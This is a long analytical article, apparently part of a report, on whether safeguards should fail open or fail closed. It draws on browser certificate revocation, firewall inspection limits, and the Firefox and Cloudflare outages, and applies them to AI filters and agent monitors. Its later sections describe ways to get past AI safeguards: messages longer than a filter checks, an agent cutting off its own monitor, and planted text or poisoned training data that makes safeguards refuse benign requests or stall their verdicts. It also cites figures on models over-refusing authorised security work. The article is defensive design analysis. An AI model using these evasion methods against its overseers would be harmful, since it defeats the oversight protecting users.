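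Test sets can't supply *p* either. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a system that gives requests a risk score and denies those above a threshold. On a test set with about two attacks for every legitimate request, a stricter threshold stopped 92 more attacks and denied 77 more legitimate requests. At that ratio, the change is worthwhile if an attack costs more than a refusal. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, the same change would deny about 1,650 legitimate requests for each extra attack it stopped. At $0.05 per refusal, that would be worthwhile if an attack costs $1,000. If 1 in 100,000 were an attack, stopping each one would cost over $8,000 in refusals, which is more than the attack would cost.

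The default can also affect how many outages there are, which the rule ignores. Attackers have a reason to cause outages under either default, to get their requests through if the system fails open or to stop the service if it fails closed. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that an attacker who can't get a harmful answer may still be able to make the system refuse ordinary requests. If either default adds many outages, the designer should compare the total loss over a year, not just the loss per request.

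### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

When *H* is very large, the threshold is too small to test. If a successful request causes $10 billion of harm and a refusal costs $0.05, blocking is better whenever *p* is above 1 in 200 billion. A service with 10 million requests a day would take about 55 years to receive 200 billion requests. No operator could show from data that *p* was below the threshold, so the safeguard should block such requests unless refusing them could cause comparable harm.

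An answer rarely causes a catastrophe by itself, so *H* should be the expected harm that one more successful request adds. If an answer raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a billion, its *H* is $10.

The length of the outage matters for the same reason. Clymer and colleagues model an inexperienced attacker who needs at least two weeks of work with the AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. When they simulated a sudden, complete loss of the safeguards, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level. On those figures, failing open for an hour would add little risk. But the simulation used example values and assumed that attackers do not benefit from sending more than a fixed number of requests a day. An attacker who saved up questions and sent them all during an outage would break that assumption. Clymer and colleagues also say their approach is hard to justify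 for harms that take only a few requests. For example, an agent could delete a company's only copy of its data with one unchecked action.

The risk of irreversible harm favours waiting, because a user can usually repeat a refused request later, but nobody can recall a leaked file. In such cases, refusing only delays the user. But some refusals also do irreversible harm. Zabolotnii, whose contract for AI agents fails closed, acknowledges that this can cause harm by delaying care or denying service, and did not measure that harm in deployment. Such harm can be hard to see in an average. If one refusal in a million led to $100,000 of harm, it would add $0.10 to *C*, tripling it in the worked example.

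*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes withholding an AI's answer when giving it would increase the risk of harm by more than a threshold amount, compared with giving no answer. It also says that this threshold needs separate analysis where withholding is itself risky.

### When nobody knows *p*

Few operators will have a good estimate of *p*. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, found no public dataset that labels real use of language models as benign or malicious. Providers have little incentive to publish one, because it would reveal how many attacks got through, create legal risks and show attackers which patterns the detectors look for. Lee assumes that between 0.01% and 5% of transactions are malicious.

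Even a range that wide can be enough to choose a default. The basic threshold in the worked example is 0.005%, which is below the whole range, so blocking has the lower expected loss wherever *p* falls within it. After the corrections for other layers and workarounds, the threshold is 0.15%, which is inside the range, so the designer needs better data. Lee's range is an assumption, though. It also includes bot farms and attempts to copy a model, which may do much less than $1,000 of harm per request, and the comparison is valid only if *p* and *H* refer to the same kinds of request.

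Showing that *p* is very small takes many labelled examples. By the formula in the previous section, showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 randomly chosen requests, none of them harmful. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), directly measuring the rates of rare failures in two language models took a few hundred thousand runs.

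When the range is too wide to settle the choice, some writers recommend the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues for using it in AI regulation when a technology poses a real but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an article about decisions in which people cannot assign probabilities, warns that maximin is tempting but has serious problems.

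Maximin ignores *p*, so a safeguard that used it would block every request during an outage even if only one in a trillion were harmful, because a $1,000 harm is worse than a $0.05 refusal. It also gives little guidance when either default could kill someone, as with an agent that helps run a hospital. Maximin is most useful when allowing could be catastrophic, refusing could not, and the plausible values of *p* lie on both sides of the threshold.

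### Who bears each loss

The rule adds up losses regardless of who suffers them, but the company that chooses the default may bear only some of them. In the third row of the table, the expected loss per request is $0.10 for allowing and $0.05 for blocking. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of the harm, allowing costs the company only $0.01. A company that bears the full cost of blocking would then fail open, even though failing closed is cheaper overall. Conversely, a company that is blamed for every harmful answer but hardly notices the users it turns away can fail closed when failing open is cheaper overall.

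Refusals can also fall repeatedly on the same people, which the average loss per refusal doesn't show. If a filter times out mainly on long messages, the system will keep refusing a user who pastes in long documents.

One remedy is to state the ratio of *H* to *C* openly, so that people outside the engineering team can challenge it. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) calculate a filter's threshold from a stated harm ratio for each deployment. None of the published defences they surveyed set its threshold according to the harm a particular deployment could cause.

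A designer who objects to trading harm to outsiders against convenience for users can limit the harm first and then minimise refusals within that limit. Clymer and colleagues set such a limit on expected harm. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* instead limits refusals of legitimate requests, using the strictest tested threshold that denies fewer than 5% of them.

### When a third option beats both defaults

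Suppose a backup check catches a share *s* of harmful requests and wrongly blocks a share *f* of legitimate ones. Without the corrections, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *s*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*fC*. It beats allowing when *psH* > (1 − *p*)*fC*, meaning the harm it prevents exceeds the loss from its false refusals. It beats blocking when (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C* > *p*(1 − *s*)*H*, meaning the loss from the refusals it avoids exceeds the harm it lets through. De Rooij and colleagues give equivalent formulas for deciding when a doctor should order an imperfect test.

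A backup that catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones loses only about $0.03 in the last row of the worked example, where allowing loses $0.10 and blocking loses $0.15. In the second row, where no other layer helps, the backup loses $0.20 and blocking loses $0.05, so blocking is still best. A weak backup is therefore most useful when the expected losses of allowing and blocking are close.

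The 80% may be optimistic. Kumar and Sahaym tested filters that look for planted false documents before a chatbot reads them. Many of the planted documents used in published tests begin with the exact question they target. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted that question, one filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. A backup that missed 76% would still do slightly better than both defaults in the last row, with a loss of about $0.08. False-refusal rates are also hard to find. Of the 21 published evaluations Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 did not report one for the threshold used.

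A backup that returns probabilities also needs an adjustment when *p* changes. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a new base rate, the overall share of harmful cases. Suppose the backup's probabilities are accurate on ordinary days, when 1 message in 100,000 is harmful. If that share rises to 1 in 1,000 during an outage, a message that the backup gives a 1% chance of being harmful should instead get about 50%. The correction assumes that harmful messages have become more common but otherwise look the same as before.

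Holding a request until the filter recovers is better than blocking it if the loss from the delay is smaller than the loss from a refusal, and better than allowing it if the loss from the delay is smaller than the harm the delay prevents. This works for an overnight report but not for a live conversation, where an hour's wait is effectively a refusal.

Degraded mode helps only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the usefulness. A mode that halves both has an expected loss midway between those of allowing and blocking, so it cannot beat the better default. But suppose a weaker model does a tenth of the harm and causes legitimate users 30% of the loss that a refusal would. With the values in the last row of the table, its expected loss would be $0.055 per request, about half that of allowing.

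A physical system may need some actions to remain available regardless of the average losses. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a safeguard for robots controlled by language models that rejects ordinary actions when its permission check fails. The safeguard can still permit a few pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. Each is allowed only under its own narrow conditions, because even stopping can be dangerous in the wrong place.

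## How attackers exploit safeguards that fail open

When a safeguard fails open during an accidental outage, most of the requests it lets through are harmless, because the outage happens at a random time. An attacker instead disables the check, or waits until it is down, and then sends a request that it would have blocked. A safeguard that fails open can therefore have an excellent record in ordinary use and still give no protection against attackers.

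In the first section's example, a filter that failed open let through 5.95% of harmful messages, assuming the 1% of missing verdicts fell at random. If an attacker can cause a missing verdict at will, all of that attacker's messages get through. The filter's availability would still be about 99%, because one person's messages barely change the total.

Most of what engineers know about this problem comes from older safeguards on networks and the web.

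### Monitors that watch from the side

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) studies network intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of attack in a network's traffic. Such a monitor receives a copy of each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, while the original travels on to its destination. If the monitor crashes, the traffic continues, so Ptacek and Newsham call this arrangement "inherently fail-open". No setting can change this, because the monitor cannot hold traffic back.

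Unlike a passive monitor, an inline gate such as a firewall has to pass the traffic itself, so if it crashes, the traffic stops unless the designer has built a way around it. Attackers who crash a firewall that fails closed also cut themselves off from the machines they wanted to reach. With a passive monitor, they can disable the protection and keep their access, which Ptacek and Newsham describe as the attacker's basic goal.

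A monitor is also easier to exhaust than the computers it protects, because it has to read all of their traffic and work out how each computer would interpret it, while each computer handles only its own. An attacker can try to use up the monitor's processor time, memory, disk space or network capacity.

In one of Ptacek and Newsham's examples, packets arrive in fragments, which the monitor has to store in order until it has the whole packet. Many monitors searched the list of stored fragments each time a new one arrived. If each search covers the whole list, 1,000 fragments take about 500,000 comparisons and 10,000 take about 50 million, a hundred times as many. Once the monitor falls behind, its buffer fills up and it loses packets before examining them.

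Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products, and none detected a standard web attack that arrived in fragments. But they tested only how the products misread traffic, so their case for resource exhaustion rests on the systems' design rather than on test results. Fourteen years later, *Evasion Techniques* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2012) still listed resource exhaustion among five common ways of evading intrusion detection and prevention systems.

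When a monitor that only raises alarms is silent, it may have found nothing wrong or it may have crashed. An AI monitor that reviews a copy of an agent's actions has the same weakness, and the agent's actions go ahead whether or not the monitor is running.

### Why browsers accepted missing answers

Web browsers have an inline check that could have failed closed, but their makers chose to let it fail open. A website's certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. If somebody steals the key, the thief can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The authority can cancel, or *revoke*, the certificate before then, but browsers have to find out. One way is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP):

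1. The browser connects to a site and receives its certificate, which includes the address of the authority's OCSP server.
2. The browser asks that server about the certificate.
3. The server returns a signed answer, typically valid for a few days, that the certificate is still good or that the authority has revoked it.
4. The browser continues or stops.

If no answer comes, the browser can fail closed by rejecting the certificate, which web engineers call hard-fail, or fail open by accepting it, which they call soft-fail.

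Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, tested how browsers respond when they cannot complete a revocation check and reported the results in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on Langley's blog, ImperialViolet. Langley routed each browser through a program that answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 opened the site with no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 also opened it and only removed an extra identity mark. Chrome 12 displayed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore, and on Windows and Mac it refused the connection only for sites that had requested stricter security.

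Browser makers had practical reasons for this. Hotel Wi-Fi often requires guests to log in on a secure page while blocking all other addresses, including the OCSP server the browser needs to check that page. Some requests also fail on ordinary connections. And if browsers required a response, one authority's outage would disable every site that used its certificates. Langley cited a large authority that needed six hours to rebuild a corrupted database.

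In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley adds that strict checking would make OCSP servers a target, because an attacker could take down many websites by overloading one server. Certificate authorities would have to pay for extra defences, and he doubts that they could afford to. When the OCSP server for Google's own websites did go down, the blog agwa.name pointed out that Edge, Safari and Firefox allow a connection if they get no proper response.

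### Why the check failed when it mattered

To impersonate a site with a stolen key, a thief has to intercept traffic between the user and the site, for example with a fake Wi-Fi access point. A thief who can do that can also block the browser's OCSP request. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

An attacker who is able to carry out the attack can usually disable the check too. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012), Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because such a belt works 99% of the time but only when it isn't needed.

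The argument is weaker if the attacker is close to the website's servers. Such an attacker can intercept the site's traffic but probably not the users' OCSP requests, and in 2011 Langley accepted that revocation would work in that case. By 2014 Langley had two replies. First, the attacker can save a signed "good" answer from before the revocation and send it with the certificate until the answer expires. Any grace period has this weakness, because an attacker can use a stored approval as easily as a legitimate user can. Second, somebody who controls a site's traffic can often obtain a new certificate for it, since authorities may test ownership by looking for a particular page on the site.

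Langley also gave a case in which a soft-fail check is worth having. An attacker can email someone a malicious program signed with a stolen key without controlling the victim's network. The revocation check fails open here just as it does in the browser, but to block it the attacker would also have to gain control of that network, which makes the attack much harder.

Some critics of Langley argued that soft-fail also protects browsers, because a browser can download a list of revoked certificates on a safe network and still have it during a later attack. ImperialViolet (2014) replied that browsers preferred OCSP, where each answer covers a single certificate. A browser that had never checked the stolen certificate would have no stored answer for it.

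The critics' point holds for complete lists, and browser makers moved toward them. From 2012, Chrome received a list of important revocations through its normal updates. An attacker can block those updates too, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, whereas the attacker has to block OCSP checks only during the attack.

The remaining difficulty was the size of the full revocation list. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), recent Chrome lists contain about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. CRLite compresses the full set so that Firefox can download it at about 300 kB a day. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and searches it locally, so an attacker can no longer block the check by cutting the connection for a few seconds. After turning on CRLite for all desktop users, Mozilla announced that it would disable OCSP for certificates that vouch only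 for a site's address. But *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) still describes soft-fail as the behaviour of most browsers.

### How expiry replaces a check that must be reachable

In 2011, Langley proposed making certificates valid for only a few days. To revoke one, the authority would stop renewing it. The browser would check the expiry date against its own clock, without contacting anyone.

Relying on certificate expiry reverses the effect of a lost connection. Under OCSP with soft-fail, a browser accepts a revoked certificate if an attacker blocks its connection to the certificate authority. Under expiry, the browser doesn't need to contact the authority. An attacker who blocks the website's connection to the authority can only prevent renewal, and browsers reject the certificate once it expires. The scheme therefore fails closed after a grace period equal to the certificate's remaining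 life.

Certificate authorities and browser makers have since adopted part of this idea. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets rules for certificates, described status services as unreliable and the enforcement of validity periods as "incredibly reliable". All four browser makers and 25 of the 30 participating authorities voted to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime, and the other five authorities abstained. According to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), the maximum falls from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

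Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, has gone further by offering certificates that last 160 hours, announced in McPherrin (2026), *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. A stolen key is then useful for less than a week, compared with up to 90 days for Let's Encrypt's standard certificates. *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, a post by Let's Encrypt's parent organisation, ISRG, says these certificates would not contain an address for revocation checks and recommends renewing them every two to three days. A site that does so has at least 88 hours left when a renewal fails, so the six-hour outage in Langley's example would do no harm.

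The six-day certificates are optional, and McPherrin says Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default, because not every site has automated its renewals. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, last updated in July 2026, says the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Even the 47-day maximum would give a thief several weeks to use a stolen key, so browsers will still need revocation lists.

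Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year, on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each request showed the authority which website the user at a given internet address was visiting. The other reason was to simplify Let's Encrypt's systems. Aas doesn't mention soft-fail, so the closure is weak evidence for Langley's argument. Some organisations still relied on OCSP elsewhere. Google's certificate authority postponed the end of its own OCSP support to May 2026 because users had asked for more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

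The same approach works for AI agents, with much shorter periods. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker, a program that checks an agent's certificate before carrying out its request. When a stored revocation status stayed valid for five seconds, a revocation stopped all requests within 5.2 seconds. When a test cut the broker off from the revocation service, it blocked every request once the stored status had expired. But with such a short period, any outage longer than a few seconds stops the agents' work.

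When approvals expire, attackers target the clock that the safeguard relies on instead of the network. Anyone who can set that clock back can make an expired approval valid again. The authority also has to learn of a theft and refuse the next renewal, or the approval will continue indefinitely.

### Firewalls that inspect only part of a request

An attacker can sometimes keep a check from reaching a verdict without breaking or blocking anything. For example, web application firewalls screen requests to a website, but many inspect only the first part of a large request to save time and memory.

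AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a firewall that inspects the first 8 KB of a request's body for some services. For others, it inspects the first 16 KB, which customers can raise to 64 KB. If the firewall allows the request, AWS forwards all of it, including the part that the firewall never inspected. Each rule has a setting for oversize requests:

| Setting | How the rule treats an oversize request | Result if the rule blocks | Result if the rule allows |
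|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Inspects the part within the limit | The rest can get through unread | The rest can get through unread |
| Match | Counts it as fitting the rule | The firewall blocks it | The firewall allows it unread |
| No match | Counts it as not fitting the rule | Other rules decide | Other rules or the general default decide |

"Match" therefore fails closed in a rule that blocks and fails open in a rule that allows. Customers who use the AWS control panel have to pick a setting, but those who configure the firewall another way, such as with a script, get "Continue" unless they change it. AWS suggests blocking oversize requests in general and adding exceptions for the large requests a site needs.

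Microsoft's Azure firewall has one setting for how much of a request's body it inspects and another for how large a body it accepts. In a 2024 guide, Microsoft recommends setting them to the same value, so that the firewall blocks any body that it can't inspect in full. Customers can lower the inspection limit to reduce delays, but harmful content may then pass. Equal limits protect a site only when the firewall is in blocking mode. In detection mode, it inspects a large body up to the limit and ignores the rest.

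One of Microsoft's demonstrations placed a malicious database command near the end of a 99.82 KB request. The firewall, which inspected up to 100 KB, blocked the request. With the 15 KB inspection limit from the guide's earlier tests and no maximum request size, the firewall would not have reached the command.

Attackers exploited these limits in December 2025, after the disclosure of a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Firewall vendors quickly added rules to protect sites that had not yet installed the fix. Two security companies, Miggo and Wallarm, reported on the attacks that followed. Miggo reported that most of the attacks it observed got past such rules by exceeding the inspection limit. Wallarm also saw oversized requests, but found that most attempts copied the published example. The two companies may have been watching different customers or different days,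 so neither report gives a reliable estimate of how common oversized requests were across the web.

Cloudflare began raising its own firewall's limit from 128 KB to 1 MB in response to the flaw. A higher limit makes attackers send more data, but the firewall still needs a rule for any data beyond the limit. Miggo recommended blocking any request of the vulnerable type that exceeded the limit.

An availability figure would not reveal these attacks, just as it would not reveal attacks on the AI filters that skip long messages. The attacker chooses the length of the request, and vendors publish their length limits.

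### When an AI filter has the same weakness

Whether failing open is dangerous depends on whether the attacker can cause the missing verdict, predict it or observe it:

| Safeguard and attacker | Cause | Predict | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive network monitor, remote attacker | Yes, by exhausting it | Partly | Rarely |
| Browser's OCSP check, attacker on the user's network | Yes, by discarding the request | Yes | Yes |
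| OCSP check on an emailed program, attacker elsewhere | Usually not | No | No |
| Firewall with an inspection limit, any sender | Yes, by exceeding the limit | Yes, from the documentation | Often, from the site's response |

Any one of these abilities can be enough. An attacker who can't cause an outage may still know when maintenance takes place, or may notice that the filter is down and act before it recovers. An AI filter's outage is unusually easy to notice, because a chatbot whose filter has failed open may answer requests it normally refuses. In the decision rule from the previous section, each ability raises *p*, the harmful share of the requests that arrive without a verdict.

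Even an attacker with none of these abilities can keep trying. If a filter randomly returns no verdict for 0.1% of messages, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one of 1,000 attempts will go unchecked. If the operator suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 1%, provided the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

Inspection limits carry over to AI most directly. The content filters described earlier also have length limits, and AWS's firewall limits apply to its Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, a service for AI agents. The sender controls the length of a message, so an application that accepts longer messages than its filter can check lets any user cause a missing verdict. Azure's remedy works here too. The application can refuse anything longer than the filter's limit, or split it into parts and check each one.

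Exhaustion attacks carry over less fully from network monitors to chatbot filters. A shared filter has to read every user's messages, just as a network monitor reads every computer's traffic. But the filter is often a much smaller model than the chatbot it protects, so a flood of messages may overwhelm the chatbot first, leaving no answer to let through. The provider can also limit how much each account sends, whereas the senders of network packets can often forge their addresses.

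The browser case applies to AI safeguards when the check starts on a machine that the attacker controls. A user may be able to disconnect a safeguard on a laptop, and an AI agent with access to network settings may be able to cut off its own monitor. The case mostly doesn't apply to a chatbot that runs in a provider's data centre, because users don't control the connection between the application and its filter.

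AI filters also make more mistakes than revocation checks. An authority's answer about a certificate it has revoked is nearly always correct, so the attacker's main way through is to block the answer. If an AI filter wrongly approves 5% of harmful messages and each attempt is independent, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one through, and doesn't have to stop any check from completing. Failing closed therefore adds the most protection when the filter is hard to fool. A chatbot can also still refuse a harmful request because of its own training, whereas a browser that accepts a revoked certificate may have no other way to detect the impostor.

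Expiry can't replace a content filter, because approval of one message is no evidence that the next is harmless. Expiry suits approvals that remain valid for a while, such as an agent's permission to use a tool, a user's confirmed age or a chip's licence.

A designer can set a different default for each cause of a missing verdict. If a message is too long or in an unreadable format, the sender has usually caused the problem, and failing closed affects only that sender. But if the filter is overloaded, failing closed blocks everybody.

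## Outages caused by safeguards that fail closed

When a safeguard fails closed, a fault in the check can stop the whole service, even if the rest of the system is working. Firefox and Cloudflare have both had large accidental outages of this kind, and researchers have shown that attackers can deliberately cause similar failures in AI safeguards.

### Firefox's expired certificate

Add-ons are small programs that add features to the Firefox browser, such as ad blocking. Since 2015, Firefox has loaded only add-ons that Mozilla has signed, because malicious ones had become a serious problem. Each add-on has its own certificate, which is signed with an intermediate certificate, which is in turn signed with a root certificate that Mozilla keeps offline. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on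 the same intermediate certificate.

That certificate expired on 4 May 2019. Firefox rechecks add-ons about every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the add-ons stopped working gradually over the next day. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* estimates that 40–50% of Firefox users have add-ons. Saint-Andre and Miller's *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019) puts the number of affected users in the millions.

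Mozilla knew when the intermediate certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement. But the team that ran the signing servers believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. In an earlier incident, expired certificates had disabled add-ons signed about a year before, and Mozilla had promised in *Recent add-on signature verification errors* to remove the date check, which it said was "never part of the original plan". As Saint-Andre and Miller explain, Firefox stopped checking the dates on the add-ons' own certificates but still checked the date on the intermediate one. Nobody tested what would happen when the intermediate certificate expired.

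Blocking the add-ons prevented almost no harm, because the expiry did not make add-ons that Mozilla had approved any more likely to be malicious. Blocking them also removed some protection. Sophos reported that Tor Browser, a privacy browser based on Firefox, could no longer load NoScript, an add-on that stops websites from running unwanted code.

About six hours into the outage, Mozilla sent an update that stopped Firefox from rechecking add-ons. This gave more time to users whose browsers had not yet run the daily check. A new certificate followed within nine hours, and most users received it 6 to 12 hours later. To issue it, an engineer had to drive to the secure site that held the root key. The add-on that installed the certificate also needed a signature, but Mozilla had switched off its signing service.

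Mozilla distributed the fix through a system for running experiments, which didn't reach users who had turned off experiments or the collection of usage data. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) reports eight versions of the fix and six extra browser releases. The last fix came out on 24 May, almost three weeks after the certificate expired.

Mozilla's engineers recommended auditing everything with an expiry date and testing on machines with their clocks set forward. Mozilla also began work on a faster update channel that didn't depend on data collection. Before another certificate, a root certificate, expired on 14 March 2025, Mozilla's *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) told users to update to a version that would keep working. On older versions, the expiry disabled add-ons and, according to Mozilla's *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate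 expiration*, disrupted copy-protected video and audio. Five days after the expiry, Mozilla reported a bug that affected some older add-ons even on updated browsers.

### Cloudflare's outages in November and December 2025

Cloudflare's bot management service uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) describes how it caused the outage of 18 November:

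1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database.
2. A query that listed the model's input features began to return duplicates, which more than doubled the size of the resulting file.
3. An automatic process sent the file to every machine in Cloudflare's network.
4. The software that handled web traffic could load at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.
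5. Websites behind Cloudflare returned error pages.

ThousandEyes (2025), an outside network monitoring company, saw the errors when Cloudflare's bot management tried to evaluate requests. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began, and all services had recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare later said the main failure lasted two hours and ten minutes.

Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Zero indicated a bot on Cloudflare's scale, so customers who blocked bots turned away real visitors. Those who didn't use the score noticed nothing. The safeguard failed closed here, whereas counting a missing risk score as zero made the safeguard in the first section's example fail open.

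The database produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This led the engineers to mistakenly suspect an attack. Customers could not log in to change their settings because logging in required passing Cloudflare's test for human visitors, which was also down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the company's own access controls kept staff from tools they needed for the repair.

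The December outage began when Cloudflare tried to close a gap in its firewall by raising the inspection limit, in response to the React flaw described in the previous section. It released that change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle the larger limit, so engineers turned the tool off through a separate system that updates every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), turning it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

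### Which Cloudflare components now fail open

After the December outage, Cloudflare said it had applied "hard-fail logic" incorrectly and would replace it in all critical components that handle traffic. It announced in spring 2026 that it had finished this work. A component that cannot read a new configuration now keeps the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, the component fails open or closed depending on whether reduced functionality is better than no service. Bot management, for example, fails open. Cloudflare also expected to let customers choose the default for some services.

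Failing open is reasonable for bot management because a few hours without bot scores would let in some unwanted automated traffic, whereas failing closed took whole websites offline. An outsider would also find it hard to corrupt a file that Cloudflare generates internally.

The argument is much weaker for Cloudflare Access, which controls who can log in to a company's private applications. During the November outage, most new logins failed and those users could not reach the applications, but people who had already logged in could continue. If Access had failed open, strangers could have entered those applications.

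### Attacks that make a safeguard refuse legitimate users

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested whether adding a short piece of text to harmless requests could make AI safeguards reject them. In their main scenario, the attacker can alter the template that a user's software adds to every request but can't tamper with the server. The attacker might do this by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into installing a malicious template.

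They tested Llama Guard, Meta's family of filter models, and several chatbots that refuse requests because of their own training. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each refused when the text came at the end of the request:

| Safeguard | Attacker knows the model's internals | Attacker can only send it queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | Not reported |
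| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | Not reported | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | 15.5% |

In two further scenarios, the attacker corrupts the model's training data. After training on 20 examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests that contained a chosen trigger phrase, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

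The main scenario requires an attacker who can alter a user's software. This limits the threat, because such an attacker could just break the software. Zhang and colleagues argue that causing refusals is less noticeable than breaking it. A user who sees refusals may blame an overcautious filter.

Changing the default doesn't help against this attack, because the filter finishes its check on time but returns the wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences against manipulated prompts. Both reduced the attack's success, but the safeguards then detected less than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly refused more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack.

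Ordinary vocabulary can cause false refusals even when no attacker is involved. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

Attackers may be able to cause refusals without access to the user's software if the system reads documents that others can edit. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) considers chatbots that look up documents before answering. The attacker plants text in those documents to make the chatbot refuse particular questions from legitimate users.

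### Attacks that delay the verdict

Some newer safeguards for AI agents use a language model that reasons in writing about each action before deciding whether to allow it. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that planted text can prolong this reasoning so much that the verdict arrives far too late. The attacker only has to put the text in a web page, file or message that the agent later reads. Text developed against one open model made eight models write roughly 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as usual.

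In a test with several agents working together, the slowest check took 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. On average, text planted in tool results or in messages between agents made checks take about 8 to 10 times as long as normal. In a coding test, text planted in a project's README file increased the total time for safety checks on a typical task from about 2 minutes to 59. The file stays in the project, so it can slow down every later session that reads it.

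The delay can spread to users who never saw the planted text. When four agents shared one safeguard that checked their actions one at a time, a single affected agent kept the others waiting for about two minutes and reduced the system's throughput by 23.3%.

A time limit on the check ends the wait but leaves the system without a verdict. Failing closed then lets the attacker block the agent, while failing open may let a dangerous action through. Zhou and colleagues consider the second outcome plausible but don't claim to have demonstrated it. Setting a short limit and failing closed would at least confine most of the damage to the agent that read the planted text.

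Replacing the reasoning model with a simple classifier would stop attackers from prolonging the model's reasoning, but it could make false refusals easier to trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted their attack because of its stronger reasoning, though they did not test that explanation.

### Keeping the last rules that worked

When an update is unreadable, an AI filter can keep using its previous list of banned patterns, thresholds or model. It then continues to return verdicts, so it doesn't have to fail open or closed. If Cloudflare's software had done this in November, it could have kept scoring requests with slightly older data.

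Old rules don't protect against the threat that prompted the update, and an attacker who can corrupt updates can keep a filter on its old rules indefinitely. The operator can set a maximum age for the rules, but then has to choose what happens when the rules reach that age. Firefox had reached a limit of this kind, because its last working certificate was the one that had expired.

An update can also be readable but wrong. For example, a new pattern might match half of all ordinary messages. To catch such errors, the operator can run each update on a stored set of harmless messages and reject the update if refusals rise sharply.

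### Asking a second check before refusing

A second check can prevent a false refusal if the application blocks a request only when both checks refuse it. How much this helps depends on the second check. Text that Zhang and colleagues developed against Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to refuse 65.8% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o only 0.7%. With GPT-4o as the second check, the attack would block at most 0.7% of harmless requests, unless the attacker found text that worked against both.

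This arrangement lets more harmful requests through, because an attacker has to get past only one of the checks. If the two checks independently miss 5% and 20% of harmful requests, together they miss 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). An operator could reduce this risk by using the second check only when refusals of a user's requests suddenly increase.

A backup may also depend on the same faulty data as the original. During the November outage, Cloudflare moved two services to an older version of its traffic software. This reduced the errors but didn't end them, because the older version had a milder form of the same problem.

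### Separating customers and releasing updates in stages

Cloudflare now runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a fault in one copy doesn't stop the others. An AI provider could do the same with its filters, or give each customer a separate queue and a limit on checking time. That would prevent the delays that Zhou and colleagues saw in agents that shared a safeguard. The provider would need more spare capacity, and separate copies can still fail together if they all load the same bad file.

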